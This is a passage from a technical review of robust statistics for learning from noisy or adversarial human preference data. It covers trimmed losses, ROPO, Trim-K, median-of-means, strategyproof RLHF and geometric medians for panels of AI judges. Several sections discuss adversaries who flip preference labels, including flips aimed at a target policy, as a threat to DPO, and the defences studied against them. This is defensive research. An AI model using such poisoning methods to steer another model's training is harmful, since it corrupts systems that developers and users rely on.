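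$$\min_\theta \; \min_{S:\,|S|=(1-\tau)N} \; \sum_{i\in S} -\log\sigma(m_i(\theta)).$$

There are far too many possible sets to try them all. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, look for a good one by alternating:

1. Fit the model to all the data.
2. Rank all the examples by their loss under the current model.
3. Drop the share $\tau$ with the highest losses.
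4. Refit the model to the rest and go back to step 2.

An example removed in one round can return in the next. Removing examples this way works for neural networks because they tend to fit correct examples first. Shen and Sanghavi saw this in four kinds of corrupted image data, so in their harder experiments they stopped the early rounds of training before the network could memorize wrong labels.

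The starting model can determine which labels are kept. Suppose 55 of 100 annotators choose answer A, 45 choose answer B, and each round trims the 20% of labels with the highest loss. If the starting model slightly favours A, all 20 trimmed labels are for B. This leaves 55 to 25, and the refitted model favours A more strongly. If the starting model slightly favours B, all 20 are for A, which leaves 35 to 45, and the refitted model still favours B. Repeating the trimming and refitting changes neither result. On a single pair, the starting model can overturn the majority in this way whenever the percentage trimmed exceeds the majority's lead, here 10 points.

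Starting from the pooled fit avoids the problem in this example. DPO has no such starting point. Every margin is zero when training begins, so all comparisons have the same loss and cannot be ranked by it until after some training.

Shen and Sanghavi proved a related result for linear regression on data from several groups, each with its own coefficients. If the procedure keeps a share of the data smaller than one group's share, and its starting estimate is close enough to that group's coefficients, its final estimate will be near those coefficients. With groups of 55% and 45%, a procedure that keeps 40% of the data could end up near either group's coefficients, depending on where it starts. The theorem doesn't establish which group is right. A later section covers evidence that loss-based trimming removes data from minority groups.

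### The right share, and twice the right share

Suppose people prefer A to B by 90 to 10, a reward difference of 2.20. An interface fault then reverses a random 10% of 100 labels. Nine of the 90 labels for A switch to B and one of the ten labels for B switches to A, leaving 82 for A and 18 for B.

| Trimming share | Labels left | Fitted reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82–18 | 1.52 |
| 10% | 82–8 | 2.33 |
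| 20% | 80–0 | no limit |

Trimming 10% brings the estimate close to 2.20 because it removes about as many labels for B as the fault added. The 18 labels for B, nine honest and nine reversed, all have the same loss, so trimming can't separate them, and about half of the dropped labels are honest. Trimming 20% removes all 18, along with two labels for A. Only labels for A remain, so the fitted difference keeps growing.

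Trimming the right share of labels overall can still remove the wrong number from individual pairs. Suppose two pairs have 100 labels each, with true preferences of 95–5 and 60–40. After 10% of the labels are flipped, the data show 86–14 and 58–42. Trimming 10% drops 20 of the 200 labels, starting with the 14 dissenting labels on the first pair, which have the highest losses. With no dissenting labels left, the estimated reward difference for that pair grows without limit. The other six labels come from the second pair, whose estimated difference rises from 0.32 to 0.48, against a correct value of 0.41.

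Shen and Sanghavi used a small set of handwritten digits to test the effect of trimming too large a share of the examples. The results below are accuracies in percent, from tests in which all the mislabelled images of a given digit had the same wrong label.

| Wrong labels | No trimming | 5 points too much | 10 points too much | 15 points too much | Clean labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.4 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 93.2 |
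| 20% | 89.9 | 91.9 | 90.9 | 89.1 | 92.9 |
| 30% | 80.7 | 89.2 | 89.8 | 88.0 | 92.8 |
| 40% | 66.7 | 85.0 | 85.9 | 79.8 | 92.4 |

When 10% of the labels were wrong, dropping 20% of the data was worse than dropping nothing, but when 40% were wrong, even dropping 55% was much better. Overtrimming is therefore most harmful when the data are fairly clean. It is probably more harmful with preference data than with digits because, unlike a digit, a close call between two answers has no correct label.

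### Ranking by loss while the model trains

In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) apply loss-based trimming to language models. They trained Llama-2-7B on Reddit summaries after reversing some of the labels, and found that the ordinary DPO loss was a poor guide to which labels were reversed. Only about 34% of the 20% of comparisons with the highest loss had reversed labels, compared with 60% under ROPO's own loss.

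That loss adds the sigmoid loss from the previous section to the DPO loss:

$$\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\Big[-\log\sigma(m) + \alpha\,\sigma(-m)\Big].$$

The main experiments use $\alpha = 14$, which reduces a label's influence from 1.0 at a margin of zero to 0.31 at a margin of −4.

The DPO loss and the sigmoid loss both fall steadily as the margin rises, so for any given model they rank the labels in the same order. The sigmoid loss's better ranking must therefore come from how it changes the margins during training. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time and 30% of labels are then flipped. The best DPO fit gives A a probability of 54% and B 46%. If a half-trained model is off by more than 4 points on each of two such pairs, it can rank a correct label as more suspect than a flipped one. The sigmoid loss has its minimum where A has a probability of 100%, so the model can be off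 by much more before it misranks the labels.

But in this example, 40% of people honestly chose B, and the sigmoid loss also ranks their labels as most suspect. Liang and colleagues define the clean label as the one that Bradley-Terry annotators would give more than half the time, so their theorem has no separate category for honest minority labels. They keep some of the DPO loss, partly because its softer probabilities might help avoid discrimination against minorities.

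ROPO alternates between training and filtering, and usually drops 20% of the comparisons. Dropping a mislabeled comparison can also remove a useful prompt, such as one meant to reduce occupational discrimination, so Liang and colleagues have the model write new answers to the dropped prompts. They pair each new answer with each of the two original answers, label the original as preferred, and add the pair with the lowest loss to the dataset. This assumes that the original answers are better than anything the current model writes.

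With Mistral-7B on the Reddit summaries, reversing 40% of the labels lowered ROPO's win rate from 79.0% to 75.8% and DPO's from 63.0% to 49.6%. The next table separates the effects of the components, giving AlpacaEval win rates in percent for Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| Noise-tolerant loss | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
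| The same, with filtering | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| The same, with filtering and new answers | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

With added flips, changing the loss raised the win rate by 1.4 and 3.7 points, and filtering then raised it by another 0.6 and 1.7. Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part of the method, but the change of loss appears to have helped more. Each win rate has a standard error of about one point, so the gains from filtering could be due to chance.

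### Averaging the margins of several reward models

A single training run can give a comparison a high loss by chance. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and averaged their margins for each pair. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs and close to zero for many others. In one of the pairs near zero, a user wanted help with a running routine and both answers only asked what kind.

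They compared this ranking with GPT-4's labels on held-out pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest average margins, 54.4% of pairs with margins near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest margins. The average margin therefore predicts well whether GPT-4 will agree with the annotator. It is weaker evidence that a label is a mistake, because GPT-4 and the ten models could all match the majority preference on a matter of taste.

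Wang and colleagues also split the training data into tenths by average margin and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on held-out pairs, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Reversing the labels in the two lowest tenths made that data useful for training, which Wang and colleagues take as confirmation that the labels were wrong.

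This result is almost inevitable because these labels were selected for contradicting the pooled fit. A model trained on them alone will tend to contradict it as well, and reversing them restores the agreement. The same would happen if every one of these labels came from a coherent group of dissenters. Using ten models doesn't help, because all ten learned from the same pooled labels.

### Ranking by possible effect on the gradient

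Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, rank comparisons without using the labels. They want to protect DPO from worst-case label flips, where an adversary reverses up to $K$ of the $N$ labels and the defender knows $K$ but not which labels changed.

Their theory covers log-linear policies, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to $\exp(\theta\cdot\psi(x,y))$ for a fixed set of features $\psi$. Let $v$ be the features of the chosen answer minus those of the other, and let $p=\sigma(m)$. The gradient of the loss on this comparison is $-\beta(1-p)v$. Reversing the label turns it into $\beta p v$, so the change is

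$$\beta p v + \beta(1-p)v = \beta v.$$

The comparison's score is the size of the change, $s = \beta\lVert v\rVert$. It doesn't depend on the parameters, so one can calculate it before training starts. The score is the same whichever answer the annotator chose, so an adversary can't change the ranking by flipping labels.

A high score means that the two answers have very different features, but it isn't evidence that the label is wrong. Trim-K removes the $K$ comparisons with the highest scores and runs DPO on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives the comparison at rank $r \le K$ a weight of $\exp(-(K+1-r)/h)$, where $h$ controls how gradually the weight changes with rank. In the main experiments, $K$ was 48,000 and $h$ was 20,000, so the weights rose from 0.09 at the top of the ranking to almost 1 at rank $K$, with an average of 0.38.

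To measure the error, Yang and colleagues compare the gradient after trimming the corrupted data with the gradient of ordinary DPO on the full, clean data. They split the gap into clean-data bias, which trimming would cause even if every label were correct, and surviving corruption, which comes from flipped labels that trimming missed. Let $s_{(1)}\ge s_{(2)}\ge\dots$ be the sorted scores and $\delta = s_{(K+1)}$ the highest score among the comparisons that remain. For any set of at most $K$ flips,

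$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{K\delta+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}}_{\text{clean-data bias}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{K\delta}{N-K}}_{\text{surviving corruption}}.$$

Suppose 10% of comparisons score 1, the rest score 0.2, and the adversary can flip 10%. Without trimming, the flips can shift the gradient by up to 0.1. With trimming, the remaining flips can shift it by at most 0.022, but removing clean comparisons can bias it by up to 0.12. This bias may be much smaller in practice, and it is zero if the remaining comparisons have the same average gradient as the full dataset.

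The bound therefore can't show that trimming is better than plain DPO, whose gradient moves by at most $\sum_{j\le K} s_{(j)}/N$, a sum that already appears in the bias term for Trim-K. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't rank methods. They also use the gradient bound to limit how far the final policy can drift, but this requires dividing by the curvature of the loss, which can be very small. A version of the method penalizes moving away from the reference model, which increases the curvature but also adds bias.

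The experiment used 160,000 comparisons from SHP, a dataset of Reddit votes, and a linear model on top of fixed text embeddings. The table gives the KL divergence from the policy that ordinary DPO learns from clean data, so lower is better. Both trimming methods were run with an assumed flip rate of 30%, even in the column where no labels were flipped.

| Method | No flips | 30% random flips | Flips on the highest-scoring 30% | 30% flips aimed at a target policy |
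|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.018 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.007 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| rDPO | – | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trimming barely helped against random label flips. Only about 30% of the comparisons that Trim-K removed had flipped labels, the same share as in the full dataset. Hard trimming reduced the divergence from 0.041 to 0.039, which is within the variation between runs, and soft trimming reduced it to 0.037. On clean data, hard trimming of 30% increased the divergence by 0.018, and soft trimming of 30% increased it by 0.007. rDPO worked far better than trimming for ordinary careless annotators.

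Trim-K did well when the label flips fell exactly on the comparisons it removes. But it did worse than plain DPO against flips aimed at a target policy, because it removed only 42% of them, along with many correct labels. Adding the penalty to Trim-K lowered the divergence to 0.118, though the penalty alone lowered it to 0.130.

Yang and colleagues compared the penalized Trim-K with a version that drops the same number of comparisons at random. The penalized Trim-K did better against both kinds of deliberate flips, but dropping comparisons at random did slightly better on clean data and with random flips.

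Trim-K removes the pairs whose answers differ most in their features, whether or not their labels match the majority, so it doesn't single out dissenters. But if length is one of those features, it removes many of the pairs that most clearly show whether a person prefers short or long answers.

### Guarantees when a share of the comparisons is arbitrary

Mandal and colleagues use the trimmed loss as one step in learning a policy from a fixed dataset, and prove a guarantee on the policy's quality when an adversary has altered a share $\varepsilon$ of the comparisons. They keep the $(1-\varepsilon)N$ comparisons with the highest likelihood and alternate as above. Their procedure starts with all parameters at zero, where every label has a probability of one half, so the first selection is arbitrary. This doesn't affect the proof, which only requires the procedure to stop near a stationary point.

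Alternating is enough if the adversary changes only labels. This adversary can also change the items' features, so Mandal and colleagues first rescale the features with a robust estimate of their covariance and filter out extreme ones. They then pass the fitted reward to a reinforcement learning algorithm that is robust to corruption.

The guarantee depends on what the comparisons cover. The theory assumes episodes of $H$ steps, with rewards and transitions that are linear in $d$ known features. The last two columns of the table leave out all factors except $\varepsilon$, so they show only how fast the error shrinks with $\varepsilon$.

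| What the comparisons must cover | Shortfall of the learned policy | $\varepsilon=1\%$ | $\varepsilon=0.01\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every direction in feature space | nearly $\varepsilon$ | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| The directions that matter for comparing the target policy with the data | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Those directions, with the target policy's average features also well represented | $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 0.10 | 0.01 |

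Coverage matters because an adversary can concentrate on topics with few comparisons. If the adversary alters every comparison on a topic, no trimming method can recover the original preferences. The full-coverage theorem rules this out by requiring the coverage constant $\xi$ to be at least $5\varepsilon$.

That requirement is strict. With one-step episodes and 100 features whose combined length is at most 1, $\xi$ can't exceed 0.04, because the variation is spread across 100 directions. The theorem then allows at most 0.8% corruption, far below most estimates of the noise in preference data. The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the features. Mandal and colleagues tested their approach only in a simulated grid world and describe fine-tuning language models as a challenge for future work.

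### Choosing how much to drop

Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, matches each label with the model's prediction for a similar answer and drops the labels that are hardest to match. It measures this difficulty as the squared distance between the two answers' embeddings plus the loss between the label and the prediction. They found that when the noise rate is known, dropping that share of labels works. In tests with added flips, the best share to drop was about equal to the flip rate. On HelpSteer, SelectiveRM lowered the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063. Pan and colleagues note that the method assumes correct labels are more consistent than wrong ones, which may not be true when the noise is systematic.

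The noise rate in real data is unknown, and the estimates for HH-RLHF in the previous section ranged from about 1% to 39%. Dropping every pair with a negative average margin, as measured by Wang and colleagues, would remove about 25%. Liang and colleagues recommend dropping 20%, because dropping 20% or 30% worked better than 10% in their tests. However, they list the fixed share as a limitation of ROPO. Overtrimming quickly does harm in fairly clean data, so it seems sensible to start well below these larger figures.

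Even when the number of wrong labels is known, it may not be the best number to assume. Yang and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in three datasets, again aiming the flips at a target policy, and tried assumed shares from 0 to 32%. They chose the best share for each run by comparing the result with the policy trained on clean data. For Trim-K without the penalty, the best share was zero in eight of nine runs and 2% in the other. With the penalty, it was 32% in eight of nine. These best shares are not estimates of the true 20%, and outside an experiment nobody has the clean policy needed to find them this way.

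Shen and Sanghavi suggest choosing the share to trim by cross-validation, which needs care with preference data. In the 82–18 example, all three trimming shares make A the better answer, so they have the same accuracy on held-out labels. Their average losses differ, but if the held-out labels have the same 10% of flips, the loss is lowest for the untrimmed estimate of 1.52. The held-out labels therefore have to be cleaner than the training labels. On carefully relabelled comparisons that split 90–10, the average loss is 0.350 without trimming, 0.326 with 10% trimmed, and infinite with 20% trimmed, so it is lowest at the correct share.

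## Median-of-means and other medians across annotators

Unlike trimming, a median doesn't require ranking the comparisons or deciding how many to drop, and it doesn't depend on how extreme an outlier is. But when opinions are lopsided, the median can be far from the mean, which is the right target for a policy that should maximize average satisfaction. Median-of-means is a compromise between the median and the mean.

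### Average in blocks, then take the median

Median-of-means splits $n$ values into $b$ equal blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of the $b$ averages. It equals the mean when $b = 1$ and the ordinary median when $b = n$.

Suppose nine annotators have each labelled enough comparisons for a separate estimate of how much better they find answer A than answer B.

| Block | Estimated reward differences | Average |
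|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Second | 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Third | 0.7, 1.3, −20 | −6.0 |

The mean of all nine estimates is −1.33, which ranks B above A although eight of the nine annotators prefer A. The median-of-means is 1.0. The −20 might belong to someone who chose B every time, since the estimate for such an annotator diverges until the software stops it. The median-of-means would still be 1.0 if the software had stopped at −20,000.

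The method works as long as fewer than half of the blocks are bad, so it can handle one bad block out of three, or ten out of 21. A bad value spoils only its own block. *Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers* (Laforgue, Staerman and Clémençon, 2020) therefore uses more than twice as many blocks as there are bad values.

That can require very small blocks. In the earlier example of 100 annotators with ten comparisons each, about 28 had infinite estimates. With three annotators per block, about 63% of the blocks would contain at least one of them, so the median-of-means would be infinite. The ordinary median would be about 2.2, close to the true weight of 2.

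### How accurate it is

Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, give a guarantee for data that may have a heavy tail but contain no bad values. It assumes independent draws from one distribution with a finite variance $\sigma^2$. Each block average then has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{b/n}$, and by Chebyshev's inequality it lands within two of these of the true mean with probability at least 3/4. The median can be further off only if at least half of the blocks miss, and the chance of that is at most $e^{-b/8}$. Setting $b = 8\log(1/\delta)$, rounded up, gives an error of at most

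$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{32\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For the plain mean, a finite variance guarantees only $\sigma/\sqrt{n\delta}$. The table compares the two guarantees for 10,000 values.

| Chance of a larger error ($\delta$) | Blocks | Median-of-means | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37 | $0.12\,\sigma$ | $0.10\,\sigma$ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 56 | $0.15\,\sigma$ | $0.32\,\sigma$ |
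| 1 in 1,000,000 | 111 | $0.21\,\sigma$ | $10\,\sigma$ |

For a single estimate at 99% confidence, median-of-means has no advantage here. It becomes useful when a rare large error would do serious harm, or when there are thousands of estimates and a few are bound to be far off by chance. On well-behaved data, it is less precise than the mean. Lugosi and Mendelson report that its variance approaches $\pi/2$ times that of the mean if the number of blocks grows slowly enough, so matching the mean's precision takes about 57% more data.

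Corrupted values add an error that doesn't shrink with more data. In *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, de Juan and Mazuelas (2025) study an adversary who can inspect the data and change a share $\varepsilon$ of it. They prove that, for distributions with finite variance, this error is at most $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for median-of-means, up to a constant factor, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Earlier work had shown that no estimator can improve on this rate for the whole class. If 1% of the data is changed, the bound is $0.1\sigma$, up to the same constant.

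For light-tailed data, the trimmed mean has a smaller remaining error than median-of-means. Its error is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, or 0.021 at 1%, compared with $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, or 0.046, for median-of-means. The larger error comes from skewness, because the averages of small blocks are skewed and their median differs from the mean. Larger blocks reduce the skew, but bad values can then spoil a larger share of them. For a class of symmetric distributions that includes the normal, skew isn't a problem and the error of median-of-means falls to order $\varepsilon$.

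### When the outliers mean it

If three of the nine annotators sincerely judge the reward difference to be −4 and the other six judge it to be 1, the plain mean is −0.67.

For the same ratings, the median-of-means can depend on how annotators are assigned to blocks. If the three dissenters share a block, the block averages are 1, 1 and −4, and the median-of-means is 1, as it would be without the dissenters. If each block contains one dissenter, all three averages are −0.67, and so is the median-of-means, which means the dissenters count as fully as they do in the plain mean.

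With random blocks, these dissenters would usually affect the result, since the chance that all three land in the same block is only 3 in 84. If two land in one block and one in another, the result is again −0.67. But how often dissenters affect the result depends on the block size. The next table assumes a large population in which 30% hold −4 and 70% hold 1, divided at random into a great many blocks.

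| Annotators per block | Median-of-means |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1.5 |
| 3 | −0.67 |
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.5 |
| Everyone (plain mean) | −0.5 |

The median-of-means estimate depends on how many dissenters are in the block with the median mean. With two annotators per block, 51% of blocks contain at least one dissenter, just over half, so the estimate falls to −1.5. With five per block, A and B tie. The estimate is close to the mean only when blocks are larger.

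Smaller minorities lose their influence more easily. If a share $q$ of annotators dissent and everyone else agrees, the dissenters have no effect when most blocks contain none of them, which happens when $(1-q)^s > 1/2$ for blocks of $s$ annotators. A 10% minority therefore has no effect with up to six annotators per block, while guaranteed protection against 10% bad values requires fewer than five. For any share, blocks small enough to guarantee protection against that many bad values also remove the influence of a sincere minority of that size.

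### Blocks by annotator or by pair

A careless annotator tends to produce many bad labels, so it matters whether median-of-means puts all of that annotator's labels in the same block. Suppose ten of MultiPref's 227 annotators are careless and each supplies the average of 184 labels, for a total of 1,840.

If all of a person's labels go into the same block, the ten careless annotators can spoil at most ten blocks, so 21 blocks of about 11 people are enough. If labels are assigned to blocks individually, the guarantee requires more than 3,680 blocks of about 11 labels. With only 21 blocks, individual assignment would put about 88 careless labels in each block, which would shift all the block averages, and therefore their median, by about the same amount.

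Another option is to keep all the labels on a preference pair in the same block. This protects against faults tied to particular pairs, such as a prompt shown with half an answer missing. It does little against careless annotators, because an annotator who labeled many pairs will appear in most blocks.

Keeping each annotator's labels together also creates the risk shown in the nine-person example. If blocks follow the order of recruitment, and one agency recruited all the annotators from one country, those annotators can fill a few blocks and the median can discard their preferences. Grouping by topic can do the same to a preference that people hold only on that topic. Assigning annotators to blocks at random makes this less likely, and repeating the analysis with several random assignments shows whether the result depends on the grouping.

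When the dataset records each annotator's group, researchers can spread each group evenly across the blocks so that its members count in every average. But this also preserves any mistake the group shares, such as one caused by a mistranslated guideline. The way annotators are assigned to blocks therefore determines which shared differences the median can discard as errors.

### From a single number to a training loss

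Training a reward model means minimizing its average loss over many pairs. One way to use a median here is to replace that average with a median-of-means, which splits the pairs into blocks, averages the loss within each block, and takes the median of those averages. Training then minimizes this median.

Laforgue and colleagues extended this to pairwise losses, which compare every item in a dataset with every other. Suppose a model has to learn from 100 rated answers which of any two has the higher rating. There are 4,950 pairs, and one wrong rating affects 99 of them. If those pairs were assigned to blocks at random, the wrong rating could affect many blocks. Laforgue and colleagues instead assign the answers to blocks and compare only answers within the same block. With five blocks of 20, the wrong rating affects one block, but only 950 of the 4,950 pairs remain.

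Ordinary preference data don't need this construction, since each comparison is already one data point with its own loss. But everything that one mistake can affect should still go in the same block, which is the reason for the construction.

Their training algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Divide the data into blocks at random.
2. Compute the average loss of each block under the current model and find the block with the median loss.
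3. Take one gradient step using only that block.

The new random division at each step keeps the algorithm from getting stuck in a poor local minimum. It also puts some dissenters in the median block from time to time. If they always shared one block, that block would usually have the highest loss, and the model would never train on it.

In their experiments, ordinary gradient descent on contaminated data moved towards a poor solution, while this algorithm came close to the result of training on clean data. The accompanying theorem is much weaker. For a loss between 0 and $M$, it bounds how much worse the trained model is than the best available one, but only at extremely high confidence levels, where the bound always exceeds $32M\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Since the excess loss can't exceed $M$, the theorem is informative only if fewer than about 1 in 1,000 items are outliers.

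There appears to be no published study that trained a reward model by median-of-means on real human preferences. A simple way to try it would be to train one reward model per block of annotators and take medians of their outputs, but the details matter. Suppose three such models score three answers to a prompt:

| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 2 |

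The three margins of A over B are 1, −2 and 1, so their median is 1. The median margins of B over C and C over A are also 1. No reward function can produce these margins, because they form a cycle. Average margins never form a cycle. Subtracting each model's average score for the prompt, then taking the median of each answer's scores instead of the median of the margins, avoids the problem. In this example, all three answers then tie.

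### Why a median of votes is a majority vote

All these medians are computed from numbers, but most preference datasets contain only choices. If a vote for A is 1 and a vote for B is 0, the median of the votes is 1 whenever A has more than half of them. The median of binary votes is therefore the majority vote, and bad votes don't change the result as long as the good votes for the winner outnumber all other votes.

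A majority vote discards the size of the majority, so 3–1 and 4–0 votes in MultiPref produce the same label. It is also less stable than the mean on close pairs. If two of 100 annotators click the wrong button, a 51–49 vote for A can become 49–51, which flips the majority label but moves the share choosing A by only two percentage points.

Median-of-means can be applied to votes without losing this information. If 70% of annotators choose A, blocks of ten typically contain seven votes for A, and the median share is 0.7. But there is little reason to do this, because votes have no extreme values. One wrong vote in 100 changes the mean share by 0.01, however careless or hostile the annotator was. A median makes more sense for quantities that can become extreme, such as a separate reward estimate for each annotator.

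### Making exaggeration pointless

An annotator with strong views has a reason to overstate them if training averages everyone's preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two annotators and two answers. The answers have two features, called detail and warmth here. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, and B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. The first annotator cares only about detail and the second only about warmth.

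If both are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so the policy gives A. The first annotator can do better by labelling comparisons as if they disliked warmth as much as they like detail. The total for A then drops to 0.5, the policy switches to B, and the first annotator's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75. In another of the paper's examples, one annotator misreporting this way reduces everyone's average reward from close to the maximum to almost nothing.

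A median removes much of this incentive. Suppose five annotators' weights on length are −1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, so the median is 1. If the last annotator claims a weight of 300, the median is still 1. If they claim −3, it falls to 0.5, which is further from the 3 they want.

The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, builds on this. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate.) It has four steps:

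1. Fit a separate Bradley-Terry model to each annotator's labels.
2. Draw a confidence region around each annotator's estimated weights.
3. Pick one set of weights from each region and take the median separately for each feature. Do this for every possible choice, to get the set of all plausible medians.
4. For each policy, find its average reward under the least favourable of these medians. Choose the policy for which this is highest.

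The last step is the pessimistic part. It discourages policies that look good only because the data say little about them.

The theory assumes that rewards are linear in $d$ known features, that each of $k$ annotators labels $n$ comparisons chosen in advance, and that the policy can set each feature independently within its allowed range. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum or minimum, depending only on the sign of the median weight, and an annotator gains nothing by exaggerating. Independence is a strong assumption for text, where more detail usually means a longer answer. It fails in the example of detail and warmth, where the policy can only choose between A and B.

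If the algorithm knew everyone's reported weights exactly, honesty would be the best strategy for each annotator whatever the others did. With estimated weights, the gain from lying is at most of order $\kappa\sqrt{d/n}$, where $\kappa$ is smaller the better that annotator's comparisons cover all the policies that might result. The shortfall in average reward, again without constants and logarithms, is at most

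$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^* k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures coverage of the best policy only. The first term is for using a median in place of a mean, and the second is for estimation error.

Because of the factor $k$ in the second term, making the bound small requires very many labels from each annotator. With 10 features, 100 annotators and $\kappa^* = 1$, the first term is 0.32, and bringing the second down to the same size takes a million labels per annotator. The factor remains even when all annotators have identical preferences, although pooling their labels would then make the estimates more precise.

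The first term also relies on a step in the proof that assumes the median of many annotators' weights is close to their mean, which can be false when preferences are skewed. If, as before, 70% of annotators have a weight of 1 on some feature and 30% have −4, the mean is −0.5 and the median is 1, and recruiting more annotators doesn't close the gap. If the feature can range from −1 to 1, the median policy sets it to 1 and the average annotator gets −0.5, while setting it to −1 would have given them 0.5. The shortfall is 1 however large $k$ is. The claim that the method approaches the best policy therefore needs a further assumption, such as preferences being symmetric around their mean.

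### The price of full honesty

A method is fully strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that, without the assumption about independent features, any fully strategyproof method with $k$ annotators can end up with only $1/k$ of the best achievable average reward, even with unlimited data.

The proof treats an election as a reward-learning problem, with candidates as answers and voters as annotators, so a strategyproof training method would give a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic voting rule that can elect at least three different candidates is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which the same voter always gets their favourite. A rule under which at most two candidates can ever win avoids dictatorship, but it may have to ignore an answer that everybody likes.

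An example with ten annotators, the first of whom is the dictator, shows where the factor $k$ comes from. The first annotator values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.99. The other nine value B at 1 and A at almost nothing. The dictatorship returns A, with a total value of about 1, although B is worth almost 10. Randomness doesn't help, because a randomized strategyproof rule is still a mixture of dictatorships and rules restricted to two candidates.

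This worst case explains why the median method needs a restrictive assumption about policies and achieves only approximate honesty. It doesn't show that honest annotators are rare or that manipulation is common.

### A geometric median for panels of AI judges

Developers also use language models as judges, and some average the scores of a panel of several models. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, replace that average with a geometric median. Each judge scores an answer on several attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness, so its scores are a point in space. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points:

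$$\hat y = \arg\min_z \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert z - y_i\rVert.$$

With a single attribute, the geometric median is the ordinary median. With several attributes, an algorithm starts at the mean, weights each judge by one divided by the judge's distance from the current estimate, takes the weighted average as the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops moving.

Suppose the correct scores on two attributes are (2.5, 2.5) out of 5. Two judges give (2, 2) and (3, 3), and a faulty one gives (0, 5).

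| Method | Combined scores | Distance from the correct scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1.67, 3.33) | 1.18 |
| Separate median for each attribute | (2, 3) | 0.71 |
| Geometric median | (2.21, 2.79) | 0.41 |

Separate medians use one attribute at a time, while the geometric median accounts for the faulty judge being far away on both attributes together.

Acharya and colleagues tested panels of three drawn from 13 open-weight models. They replaced a share of the judges' scores with bad ones and measured the error against reference scores, which came from people for HelpSteer2 and from GPT-4 for UltraFeedback. The results depended heavily on the kind of bad score:

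- When 30% of the scores had each attribute set at random to its minimum or maximum, a panel with 38 billion parameters in total had an error of 1.18 on HelpSteer2 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean.
- When the bad scores were all zeros, or mirror images of the correct ones, the two methods stayed within about 0.3 of each other.
- When the bad scores came from a shifted Cauchy distribution, at a rate of 40%, the mean had an error of about 4,951 and the geometric median about 9.2.
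- With no added errors, the geometric median was up to 6.4% worse than the mean, and typically about 1% worse.

The first result is the best evidence for the method because both estimators used the same three judges. The panel also had a lower error than Mistral-Large-3, a single judge with 675 billion parameters, which had an error of 1.55. But that judge also had 30% of its scores replaced, and with only one judge, no other scores can offset a bad one.

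The Cauchy result is less impressive than its ratio makes it look, because HelpSteer2 scores run from 0 to 4 and an estimate with an error of 9.2 is also useless. Rejecting scores outside the scale would prevent both failures. Acharya and colleagues also proved that the mean's bias is unbounded under any contamination, but this too requires scores outside the scale. On a scale of 0 to 4, 10% bad scores can bias the mean by at most 0.4 per attribute.

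In a control experiment, the replacement scores were the correct scores plus moderate random noise. The mean and the geometric median both became more accurate as the share of replacements rose, presumably because the replacements were better than the judges' own scores. The mean did slightly better. The geometric median is thus useful against errors biased in one direction, but has no advantage against random noise.

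Naturally occurring failures were mostly rare. On average, the judges' output was unreadable for 0.6% of HelpSteer2 samples and 3.4% of HelpSteer3 samples, though the smallest model reached 33% on HelpSteer3. Unreadable output is also easy to detect and discard without robust statistics. Acharya and colleagues say the most important next step is a large test on natural failures, with a downstream alignment task.

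### What three judges can't do

With three judges, the geometric median is robust to one bad judge, but it can follow two bad ones. If judges fail independently, the chance that at least two of the three are bad on the same answer is 3% at a failure rate of 10%, 22% at 30% and 50% at 50%. With five judges, the chance of a bad majority at a 30% failure rate is still 16%.

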